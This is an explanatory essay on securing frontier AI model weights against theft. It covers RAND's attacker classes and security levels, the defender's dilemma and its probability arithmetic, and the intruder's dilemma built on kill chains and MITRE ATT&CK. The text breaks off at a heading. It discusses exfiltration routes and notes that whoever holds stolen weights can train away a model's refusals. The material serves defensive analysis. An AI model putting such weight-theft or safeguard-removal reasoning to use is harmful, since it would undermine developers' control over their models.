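# Protecting frontier AI model weights: does the attacker really have the advantage?

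## Model weights, who would steal them and the five security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them. They hold nearly everything that training produced, including what the model knows, how well it reasons and which requests it tends to refuse. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission. Some companies publish their weights, which leaves nothing to steal, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their strongest models private. Security specialists disagree, sometimes sharply, about whether a company can keep its weights private once a capable government wants a copy.

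### Why a copy is worth stealing

The most obvious reason to steal a model's weights is to avoid the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The computing power used in frontier training has grown roughly fivefold a year, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), so a thief today probably avoids a much larger bill. Running a trained model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

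A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, filter answers and close accounts, but these controls don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The stolen model would still have any refusals the developer trained into it, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

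No one can recall a copy of a model's weights once it is out. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks involved copies that the companies had shared with outsiders. No developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a frontier model.

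Stolen weights lose value over time, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare weights with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind the training. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but stolen insights help with every model the thief builds afterwards. A government that steals this year's model and has no strong laboratory of its own will need to steal next year's as well, and delaying a theft by a year helps the defender even if the theft then succeeds. Weights are also easier to guard than insights. An employee can reveal an insight in a conversation at a party, whereas weights take up terabytes and a company can keep them on a few servers that it controls.

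Distillation is different from theft of weights, though people often confuse the two. In distillation, someone asks a model many questions through its ordinary interface and trains a second model to imitate the answers. The original weights never leave the developer's servers. The second model may be a very good imitation on the topics the questions covered, but making it takes computers and engineers. RAND included distillation in its catalogue of attacks because its subject was the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. In 2024 it gave even the strongest states only a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success with distillation, but added that this could change very quickly. Even perfectly secure storage would not prevent distillation, so the developer has to counter it at the interface by limiting accounts and queries.

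### Who would want one

A criminal group could sell the weights, a competitor could use them to save years of work, and an employee with a grievance might take them. States are the hardest attackers to stop because they can combine hacking with spies and wiretaps, and they can be patient. The companies evidently take the threat seriously, as *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from the intelligence world. It quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who thinks spies target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries.

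RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies ran 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million on its own. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, but a company is in a much worse position if its own government is willing to raid it.

### Six terms, and a museum

Arguments about weight theft use a few specialist terms, which a museum burglary can illustrate. The thief in this example wants one particular painting.

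- A foothold is the first point inside a network that an intruder controls, usually far from the target. The thief has got as far as the cloakroom.
- A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of, so that no fix exists. The museum's locks have a fault that the locksmith has never heard about.
- An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, such as a guard with debts.
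- Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion. If the thief slips in on Monday and the guards find out on Friday, it is four days.
- A red team is a group of people, or AI systems, whom an organisation authorises to attack it as a test. The museum hires its own burglars.
- Exfiltration is copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission.

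Exfiltrating model weights differs from stealing a painting because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The defender can't discover the theft by noticing that something is missing, so they have to detect the intruder or the copying itself.

### Attackers and levels

Much of the more specialised vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers listed 38 attack vectors, meaning individual techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

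- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The list includes a technique if the researchers found evidence of its use in the real world, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The vast majority meet the first criterion, meaning attackers have already used them.

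The researchers then defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The table gives RAND's upper bounds for each class. The last column shows how many of the 38 vectors RAND's experts thought were more than 80 per cent likely to succeed when used by that class.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Vectors above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | 0 |
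| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | 0 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | 2 |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institution, standard operation | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million | 9 |
| OC5 | Top cyber-capable institution, top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | 20 |

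Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3 because they have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but much better access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same.

The classes describe operations, so one state can fall into several. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most, each with ten times the staff and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. The threat therefore depends heavily on how badly a government wants the weights. No outsider can measure that, but it presumably increases as the models improve.

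Each attacker class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to withstand that class. RAND estimated which classes had a better than about 20 per cent chance of succeeding with each attack vector, and generally put the countermeasure into the lowest level whose attackers met that threshold. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 contains everything in SL3. RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard operations by leading institutions. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", but in 2024 RAND thought that level was not yet achievable.

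The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted its attacker definitions unchanged in July 2026, and journalists now use its levels as shorthand. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that places both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes that assessment.

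### How the experts judged

The table's last column is based on interviews with 32 people: government security staff, security specialists from industry, current and former staff of frontier AI companies, and two experts on insider threats. They rated each vector for each class from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). RAND's researchers showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them in person. The researchers set aside an opinion only when the record clearly contradicted it, for instance when an expert said attackers of a given class could not do something they had already done. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than true averages.

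This is a sensible way to pool partly secret knowledge, and I trust the broad ordering it produces. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and 5 for the top states, and armed break-in rises from 1 to 4 across the same range.

 

The scores are much weaker as a forecast of theft. Each one covers a single step, which counted as a success if it brought the attacker nearer to the weights, even when several more steps had to follow. The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, so they overstate the attacker's chances against a better defended AI laboratory. The definition of success leaves out whether the defender would notice. But the scores can also understate the risk, because each covers only one operation, and an attacker class that makes many attempts is more likely to succeed at least once.

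RAND thought its assessments might well understate the threat. Capable states probably have techniques that outsiders have not seen, and many of the national security experts in the study said the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. That is a fair reason to be cautious about any estimate based on detected attacks, though outsiders cannot check the experts' claim.

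The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the numbers are least reliable for the attackers who matter most here. Opinions ranged from SL3 measures being enough to stop every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The expert judgement RAND gathered does not settle whether theft by a determined state is close to inevitable or whether a defender can make it unlikely.

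### Getting in and getting out

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating the claim that a capable attacker can get in somewhere with the claim that the attacker can get the weights out.

The first claim is hard to dispute. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies. A large company has thousands of laptops, accounts and suppliers, and a state with a year to try could very likely gain control of at least one of them.

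The second claim requires much more than the first. Under RAND's scoring rules, running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count as a success, because it brought the attacker no closer to the weights. The intruder would still have to find the systems that hold the weights, gain access to them and move terabytes of data out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real campaign typically chains together several attack vectors from different categories. The developer can partly control how hard these steps are by deciding how many copies of the weights exist, who can access them and how fast data can leave. That control is limited because a model that serves customers has to run on machines that can be reached, at least indirectly, from the internet.

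The 38 vectors are discouraging for the defender if each is a separate way in, because the defender then has to attend to all of them. But if an attacker has to combine several in sequence, every step must work and go unnoticed, which gives the attacker many chances to fail.

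## The defender's dilemma: one way in is enough

People who doubt that a company can keep its weights from a determined state usually have in mind the defender's dilemma, the argument that the defender must close every way in while the attacker needs only one. The argument is older than modern AI, and its best-known wording comes from the IRA's statement after the 1984 Brighton bombing.

### From Brighton to computer security

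In October 1984 the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), a paramilitary group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party's annual conference. The bomb killed five people, but the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was unhurt. An Phoblacht (2016), an Irish republican newspaper, reprinted the IRA's message to the government: "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always." A police dog handler had searched Thatcher's suite and some other first-floor rooms but went no higher, and the bomb was on the sixth floor.

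Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the same idea to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He again used the IRA as the example, imagining a member called Paddy who wants to break into a British Army computer and steal a list of informers. The paper helped to start a new field, the economics of information security. The basic idea has hardly changed since. *Core Collapse* (2026), an industry paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, says: "An attacker only needs to find one working path to their objective."

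### The premises and the sum

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. There are very many ways in.
2. The defender cannot close them all.
3. The attacker needs only one.
4. Attempts are cheap, and an attacker who fails can try again.
5. Getting in amounts to getting the asset.

The first three lead to a short calculation. Suppose there are *n* ways in and each works with probability *p*. If they are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 200 ways in, each with a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. The attacker has about an 87 per cent chance of finding one that works, even though each one looks well defended.

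The table gives the same result for other values.

| Ways in | 0.1% each | 1% each | 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A defender whose system has 200 ways in must reduce the risk from each to about 1 in 3,900 to keep the total risk below 5 per cent. Removing ways in works about as well as securing them. Twenty ways in at 1 per cent each carry about the same total risk as 200 at 0.1 per cent each, and removing 180 may well be easier.

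The formula also covers repeated attempts, with *n* as the number of tries, but it holds only if the outcomes are independent. If all 200 ways in depended on one login system, so that they all worked or all failed together, the attacker's chance would be 1 per cent instead of 87 per cent. Real organisations fall somewhere between these extremes.

### One man against ten million hours

Anderson's example shows why a much larger defending team may not help. He supposed that a big product such as Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. The attacker, Paddy, has a day job and can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. The defender, Brian, is responsible for the security of the army's systems. He has the source code, dozens of people with doctorates and help from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent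 of 10 million hours of testing a year. To stop Paddy, Brian has to find the same bug that Paddy will find, and find it first.

With a million bugs to hit, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. In the first year, Paddy finds one bug and Brian finds about 10,000. That is 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 99 per cent chance that Brian has missed Paddy's bug. The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, but Brian would need 100 million hours to find that many, ten times what Anderson gives him. The error makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is. With Anderson's inputs, Paddy has found ten bugs after ten years, and Brian has found, on average, about one of those ten.

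Paddy can use any bug, but Brian has to find the particular one that Paddy finds. To have a 90 per cent chance of doing so within the first year, Brian would need about 2.3 billion hours, or 2.3 million for every hour Paddy spends.

Anderson looked for ways to overcome this disadvantage. If only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, or a grey market in which to swap discoveries, but Brian still knows only 1 per cent of the bugs that matter. If one fix, such as a better compiler, removes half of the dangerous bugs, Paddy's work doubles, which helps Brian but is hardly decisive.

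A more promising approach is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find its bugs. Anderson did not expect makers of general-purpose software to do this, because it would inconvenience the outside developers they want to attract. An AI company protecting its own weights doesn't have that problem, though its researchers may well complain. If the critical part had only 100 bugs, each as hard to find as before, Paddy would need 10,000 years on average to find one. An attacker with Brian's 10 million hours a year would need about one year. Shrinking the critical part therefore helps much more against amateurs than against states, unless the defender also removes the remaining bugs.

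The example leaves out everything that happens after Paddy finds his bug. Anderson assumes that a working bug gets Paddy the list of informers.

### Weakest links and highest walls

Economists have a more general account of when one weak point ruins a defence. Jack Hirshleifer described Anarchia, an island where each family maintains its own section of the flood wall. The sea comes in through the laziest family's section, so the whole island's protection depends on the weakest link. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a city under missile attack, whose safety depends on the single best defensive shot. Anderson retells the story in *Economics*, a chapter of his 2020 security textbook.

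Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied the idea to computer systems and compared three rules. If two people put in efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂, protection may depend on:

- the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ (total effort)
- the smaller of the two (weakest link)
- the larger of the two (best shot)

In Varian's model, people choose their own level of effort. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. When it depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain relative to cost sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort. If people's costs differ, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

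Real systems mix these rules. Anderson points out that a program's correctness may depend on its most careless programmer, while testing depends on everyone's combined effort and the overall design may depend on one good security architect. The security of a company's outer boundary depends mostly on its weakest link, so a well-run team's precautions help little if another team on the same network ignores security rules.

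Varian also used walls to explain best shot. If a city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters, because an attacker has to get over all of them. This is a good description of weights behind several barriers inside a company. A company can therefore be a weakest-link system at its edge, where the defender's dilemma applies, and closer to a best-shot system further in.

A weakest-link problem also calls for central authority over the defences. Medieval Venice could flood through any neglected defence, and its merchant families elected a doge with near-dictatorial powers over flood protection. The equivalent in an AI company would be a security team that can overrule product and research teams, or revoke access to the weights for teams that don't need it.

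### Counting the ways in

The first premise is true of almost any large company taken as a whole. Many of the ways in are not of the company's own making. *Core Collapse* notes that a typical business application may rely on hundreds of outside software packages, maintained by separate projects with their own security habits. A company can choose its packages and limit what they can do, but it cannot prove that they are all clean.

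The company has more control over the number of ways to reach the weights, because it can keep them in a few places. It can't confine algorithmic insights this way, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against insights. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence operations and other non-technical threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

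To protect insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means storing each insight on fewer devices and letting fewer people know all of it. This is hard on researchers, whose work depends on talking to each other. Centralising weights disrupts their work less, because most conversations about a model don't require anyone to have a copy of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think an organisation might reasonably aim for level 4 protection for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

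Under the formula, a company that reduces 200 ways in to 20, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, cuts the attacker's overall chance from 87 per cent to 18 per cent. Reducing them to five cuts it to 5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and outsiders have no such count for a real AI company. But the comparison shows that the first premise depends partly on how the company arranges its systems. The company can also make its position worse, because every additional data centre that serves the model, and every employee or partner with a copy, is another place to defend.

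### Whether the defender can close them

The second premise is hard to deny if taken literally, because no large organisation has removed every flaw from its systems. The more useful question is whether removing flaws makes the attacker's task noticeably harder.

Security economists argued about this in the 2000s, and Anderson's chapter summarises the dispute. Eric Rescorla argued that software contains so many flaws that removing one hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding another. He concluded that frequent disclosure and patching were an unnecessary expense unless attackers were likely to rediscover the same flaws. Ashish Arora and colleagues replied with data showing that public disclosure made vendors fix bugs faster. Attacks rose at first, but the number of reported vulnerabilities fell over time. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that the rate of newly disclosed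 flaws in the core of the OpenBSD operating system had declined over six years.

If a supply of bugs can run down, as the OpenBSD result suggests, then Brian's work in Anderson's example is not hopeless, at least for stable, carefully maintained software. The result is weaker evidence about an AI company's systems, which change all the time and so keep acquiring new bugs.

Some of the people who find flaws also have reason to keep them from the defender. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff discover a new flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would also get credit for its own successful operations, while foreign successes against Americans would mostly stay hidden. Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia later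 modelled an agency with both defensive and offensive duties, and concluded that it would stockpile flaws if it could ignore the costs to everyone else. A company facing a state should therefore expect the state to know some ways in that the company doesn't.

A company can still protect itself against flaws it doesn't know about by putting barriers in front of them or removing the system that contains them. *Core Collapse* recommends this kind of structural change over trying to patch faster than attackers can work. It also notes that attack paths often share a dependency, so one measure, such as a second login factor or a filter on outgoing data, can block many of them at once. Ranking systems by importance has limited value, because an attacker can start from a system the company ranked low, and forgotten systems often connect to important ones.

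So the second premise is true but proves less than it seems to. The defender can leave many ways in open and still do well if few of them lead anywhere near the weights.

### What an attempt costs

The saying comes from the IRA's Brighton attack, which fits the fourth premise badly. The IRA spent two years planning the attack and scouted two earlier party conferences. A palm print on a hotel registration card identified the bomber. In June 1985 police arrested him along with four others, who were preparing a series of bombings in British tourist resorts, and disabled a device already in place at a London hotel. The attackers needed to be lucky only once, but each attempt took a lot of work and put the next one at risk.

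Attempts on computers are generally much cheaper. A criminal can send the same fraudulent email to thousands of organisations and needs only one to fall for it. *Core Collapse* puts the cost of choosing a target at close to zero, and AI is making attempts cheaper still. But part of this advantage comes from the freedom to choose a victim. A thief who will take anyone's customer records can pass over well-defended companies, while a thief who wants the weights of one of the best models has only a handful of possible victims. *Core Collapse* calls the careful study of a few targets a "differentiated" attack and says it traditionally took weeks or months and scarce expertise.

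The tools can also be expensive. According to Anderson's chapter, zero-days for platforms such as the iPhone could sell for a million dollars or more by 2020. RAND's 2024 report puts the budget of an OC4 operation at up to $10 million, which would buy ten at most at that price. Each use also carries some risk that the defender discovers the flaw and the vendor fixes it. For an OC5 operation with up to a billion dollars, the price hardly matters.

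In Varian's model, each side weighs the cost of a unit of effort against the value of winning. If the defender's ratio of cost to value is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacker keeps trying.

As an invented example, suppose a unit of effort costs either side $1 million. The company values its weights at $1 billion and a foreign state values a copy at $500 million. The ratio of cost to value is 0.001 for the company and 0.002 for the state, so the state gives up. If the state comes to value the copy at $2 billion, its ratio falls to 0.0005 and the company has to defend itself with everything it has, although nothing about its defences has changed. The model also assumes that one unit of attack cancels one unit of defence, which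 favours the defender if bug-hunting is anything like Anderson's example.

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security at Cornell University, similarly argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that cyberspace as a whole has no single balance between attack and defence. A balance exists only between particular opponents, and she defined it as the value of attacking minus its cost, compared with the value of defending minus its cost. She argued that these costs depend mainly on how well an organisation can create and manage complicated technology, and that attackers have done well largely because defenders have managed their systems badly and because attackers often have simpler goals.

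Slayton tested this on Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. She concluded that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. Stuxnet is one of the most famous successful attacks on computers, so her finding is useful evidence against the idea that such attacks are always cheap.

Slayton's analysis of Stuxnet is less reassuring for the owner of a valuable model. Stuxnet had to cause precise physical damage, which she regarded as unusually expensive, whereas a thief only has to copy files. She also estimated that both sides probably saw the benefits as about a hundred times greater than the costs, and so doubted that decision-makers paid much attention to cost. A government that sees a similar return in stealing a frontier model will not give up because a company has doubled or tripled the cost of the theft.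 Her emphasis on skill probably applies better to model theft, and it implies that one company could be much harder for the same attacker to steal from than another with the same budget.

The fourth premise therefore holds for a state's early attempts to get in somewhere, which take few resources. It is doubtful for a full operation against the weights, because such an operation takes skilled people and may reveal methods the state would rather keep for other targets.

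### What RAND modelled in 2015

RAND studied the dilemma for ordinary companies well before its work on AI. Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 chief information security officers for *The Defender's Dilemma*. The officers felt that attackers had the advantage and would keep it. They had no way to tell whether they were spending enough on security. Some thought they were, while others wanted to spend more. Most said they would use extra money for measures centred on people.

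Libicki and colleagues then built a model of the security choices a company makes from 2015 to 2025. The company can train its staff, buy security tools, restrict the devices employees bring to work, or "air-gap" parts of its network by isolating them electronically from the internet. It tries to minimise the sum of what it spends on security and what it loses to attacks. A tool may lose some of its value once attackers learn to get round it.

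In the model, the quality of the software a company ran strongly affected its losses, and no combination of its own measures could make up for bad software. Weak security in smart devices was easier to offset. Losses fell when companies needed less networking, and total costs fell when air-gapping became cheaper. These results fit the second premise fairly well, since a company cannot repair the software it buys, but they also support isolation as a response.

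The model's goal of keeping total losses low suits a retailer, which suffers some losses from hacking every year, better than an AI laboratory. An AI company that loses the weights of its best model suffers one very large loss that it can't reverse, and a low average over many years does little to make up for that. Libicki and colleagues recognised that states are a special case. Most hackers drop a target that costs too much to break into, but an organisation facing a determined intelligence service needs a system "fairly close to being impenetrable".

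They also divided serious intrusions into two stages. Attackers first penetrate an end user's computer, then use it to move through the network and compromise their target. Good software on users' machines helps stop the first stage. Stopping the second depends more on how well the defender watches the whole network.

### From a way in to the weights

This division is a problem for the defender's dilemma, because "way in" can refer to either stage. It may mean a way to get a foothold, such as control of one employee's laptop. On that reading, the first four premises are roughly true: there are a great many ways in, the defender can't close them all, one is enough, and attempts are often cheap. But these premises establish only that the attacker will get a foothold.

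Alternatively, a "way in" may mean a complete route that ends with a copy of the weights outside the company. The fifth premise is then true by definition, but there are far fewer such routes, each is much less likely to work, and trying one takes more effort. The 87 per cent figure applies to weight theft only if one counts ways in using the first meaning but assumes, as in the second, that getting through any one of them yields a copy of the weights.

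The risk of theft also depends on *s*, the chance that an intruder with a foothold goes on to copy out the weights. If each route succeeds or fails independently, the chance of theft is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. With the same 200 ways in at 1 per cent each, that is still 87 per cent when *s* is 100 per cent, as the fifth premise assumes. It falls to 18 per cent when *s* is 10 per cent and to 2 per cent when *s* is 1 per cent, even though the defender has closed none of the 200 ways in.

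*Core Collapse* contains a version of the same calculation, although it concludes overall that attackers have a structural advantage. Its formula multiplies the chances of getting past each layer on a path, then combines the results across paths. If a path has three layers and the attacker beats each one 10 per cent of the time, the path works once in 1,000 attempts. With 100 such paths, the attacker's overall chance is about 9.5 per cent. That chance would be almost 100 per cent with one layer on each path, and about 1 per cent with four.

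The Cloud Security Alliance offers these numbers as illustrations, not measurements, and warns that real paths and layers are not fully independent. One weakness that disables several layers would remove much of the protection gained by combining them. In the worked example, a direct attack on a well-protected database succeeds once in a billion attempts, but a route through a developer's own computer succeeds about once in 2,200. Nearly all the risk comes from the second path, so making the database ten times safer would barely reduce the total risk. Extra layers help only if they cover every path, including those that employees created for convenience.

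The fifth premise is close to true in some situations. Someone may be able to steal an algorithmic insight just by hearing the right conversation. When a company gives copies of its weights to outsiders, as Meta and Mistral had done before their models leaked, one careless or disloyal recipient is enough for a leak. And an employee who can already read the weight files has completed most of the steps needed to steal them. In all these cases, the risk depends on how many people have access. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance of betraying the company in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal that year would be 63 per cent with 1,000 people and about 5 per cent with 50.

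An outside intruder who begins on an ordinary laptop is in a much worse position. The defender's dilemma is a good reason to expect that a capable state will get onto such a laptop, but not that it will get from there to the weights unnoticed, the step that supporters of the opposing argument dispute.

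## The intruder's dilemma: each step can be detected

The opposing argument got its name from a short blog post, Bejtlich's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). Richard Bejtlich, an American intrusion detection specialist, had disputed the defender's dilemma on and off for three years with Dave Aitel, who ran a security mailing list, and some of its readers. He felt he was making little progress, so he reduced his case to two slides. One described the defender's dilemma. On the other, he wrote that the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start a response across the whole organisation.

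Bejtlich conceded that in most organisations, an intruder with a foothold could quickly take over the rest. But each additional computer the intruder touches gives someone another chance to notice, so a bigger intrusion is more likely to be detected. In the museum, a burglar may get into the cloakroom through any unlocked window, but then has to cross several guarded rooms. Five years later, Aitel himself called the old saying "rather facetious" in *C2* (2014), a thread on his mailing list.

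### Seven stages

Most later versions of the argument use the structure in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The paper adapts the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it means the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. A kill chain for intrusions is a sequence of stages that must all succeed for the attacker to reach the goal. The table lists the paper's seven stages and, in general terms, what a defender may be able to observe at each.

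| Stage | What the intruder does | What the defender may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and studies a target | Unusual interest in the company's website |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious software | Nothing yet, but perhaps telltale features when it arrives |
| Delivery | Sends it to the target | A message that looks wrong to a user or a filter |
| Exploitation | Gets it to run | A program behaving oddly |
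| Installation | Makes the access last | New or altered software |
| Command and control | Directs the computer from outside | Unexpected traffic to an outside server |
| Actions on objectives | Pursues the goal, such as copying data | Unusual entries in the records of who opened what |

Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a blog post by someone who writes detection rules for a living, describes all but one stage of an intrusion as detectable. The exception is weaponisation, because it happens on the intruder's own machines.

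Hutchins and colleagues argued that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, and concluded that even well-funded, persistent attackers "have no inherent advantage over defenders". This differs slightly from Bejtlich's claim, which is about detection. A mitigation, such as a filter that blocks a malicious email, ends the attempt, while a detection only alerts the defender to it.

The seven stages also divide a weight theft very unevenly. The first six end with the intruder in control of one computer, and the seventh covers everything from there to reaching the weights and getting them out. That suited Lockheed's team, who wanted to stop intrusions early and complained that conventional practice began only after a computer had been compromised. An AI company needs a more detailed breakdown of the seventh stage.

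### From a chain to a catalogue

MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, produced the most widely used version of that picture. From 2010 it ran a research project on a closely monitored part of its own network. One team imitated known groups of attackers while another tried to spot them, assuming the attackers were already inside. The teams needed a common vocabulary, so in 2013 MITRE began ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes this history. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

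A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October version for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and 703 strategies for detecting them. In April MITRE split the tactic of evading defences into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". The distinction matters to anyone who relies on alarms, because an intruder may hide from them or disable them.

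Unlike the stages of the kill chain, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an intruder may skip some of them, because attackers' goals change during an operation, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. MITRE regards the two models as complementary, but ATT&CK has largely replaced the kill chain for detection work. Under ATT&CK, the number of chances to detect an intruder depends on the route the intruder takes. An intruder who crosses five computers may have to repeat the same few behaviours on each, which gives the defender far more chances than the kill chain's seven, while one who already has a suitable password may give the defender only two or three.

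### What the argument assumes

David Bianco, then a security engineer at the American retailer Target, gave the argument its other common name, the attacker's dilemma. In Bianco's *Five Lies and a Truth* (2021), a conference talk, he objected that the defender's dilemma covers only the point of entry. "Attackers have to get it right through the entire attack," he said, while defenders need to detect them once. Put together, the versions by Bejtlich, Lockheed's team and Bianco make four assumptions:

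- An attack on something valuable takes many steps.
- Each step leaves traces.
- The defender knows the network better than the intruder does.
- One detection is enough to start a response.

The assumption that an attacker must take many steps holds for an outsider, though not for an employee who can already read the weights. An outsider with a zero-day still has further steps to take because, as Bianco points out, it provides only a foothold. Magonia adds that even Stuxnet, which was exceptionally advanced, used just four zero-days. An attacker who wanted to use an unknown flaw at every stage would need more of them than almost anyone has ever used in one operation.

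Traces are harder to use than the slogan implies. Strom and colleagues warn that detecting every technique in the catalogue is unrealistic, and that many of the behaviours listed should not trigger an alert. Attackers use real employees' accounts and run the same administrative commands that a company's own technicians run every day. Logs record both, but an analyst who got an alert each time would soon stop reading the alerts. This is a serious problem for an AI company, where researchers open large files at odd hours for good reasons.

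Even a correct alarm can be missed. APNIC's *Defenders have to be right 100% of the time* (2019), from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, largely shares Bejtlich's position but admits that a team may miss an alert among thousands of false ones. Securosis' *Force Attacker Perfection* compares a good defence to a heist film, in which the thieves face hurdles on the way in, while inside and on the way out. But it concedes that hardly any company gets its central alerting system to work as intended without enormous expense. The chance of detection therefore depends on both how often monitors raise an alarm and how often analysts follow it up. If monitors raise an alarm at 80 per cent of an intruder's steps and analysts properly follow up one alarm in four, the chance of detection is 20 per cent per step. Better monitors could raise that to 25 per cent at most, whereas following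 up half the alarms would double it.

The claim about knowing the network is probably the weakest. Zeltser, in *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, compares the defender to the English at Agincourt in 1415, who chose a narrow field between woods that confined a much larger French army. A company can likewise make everyone log in through one service and watch that service carefully. Zeltser also quotes Bianco's remark that attackers usually have "imperfect knowledge of their environment". But the defender's knowledge is often imperfect too. Bejtlich's main condition was visibility, and he noted that security teams often lack it because other departments own the computers. Bianco, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, has since accepted that attackers who use AI can explore much more thoroughly, which narrows the gap in knowledge.

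An alarm is too late if the weights have already been stolen. Even if it comes earlier, the defender still has to find the intruder and shut them out.

### The two dilemmas in one formula

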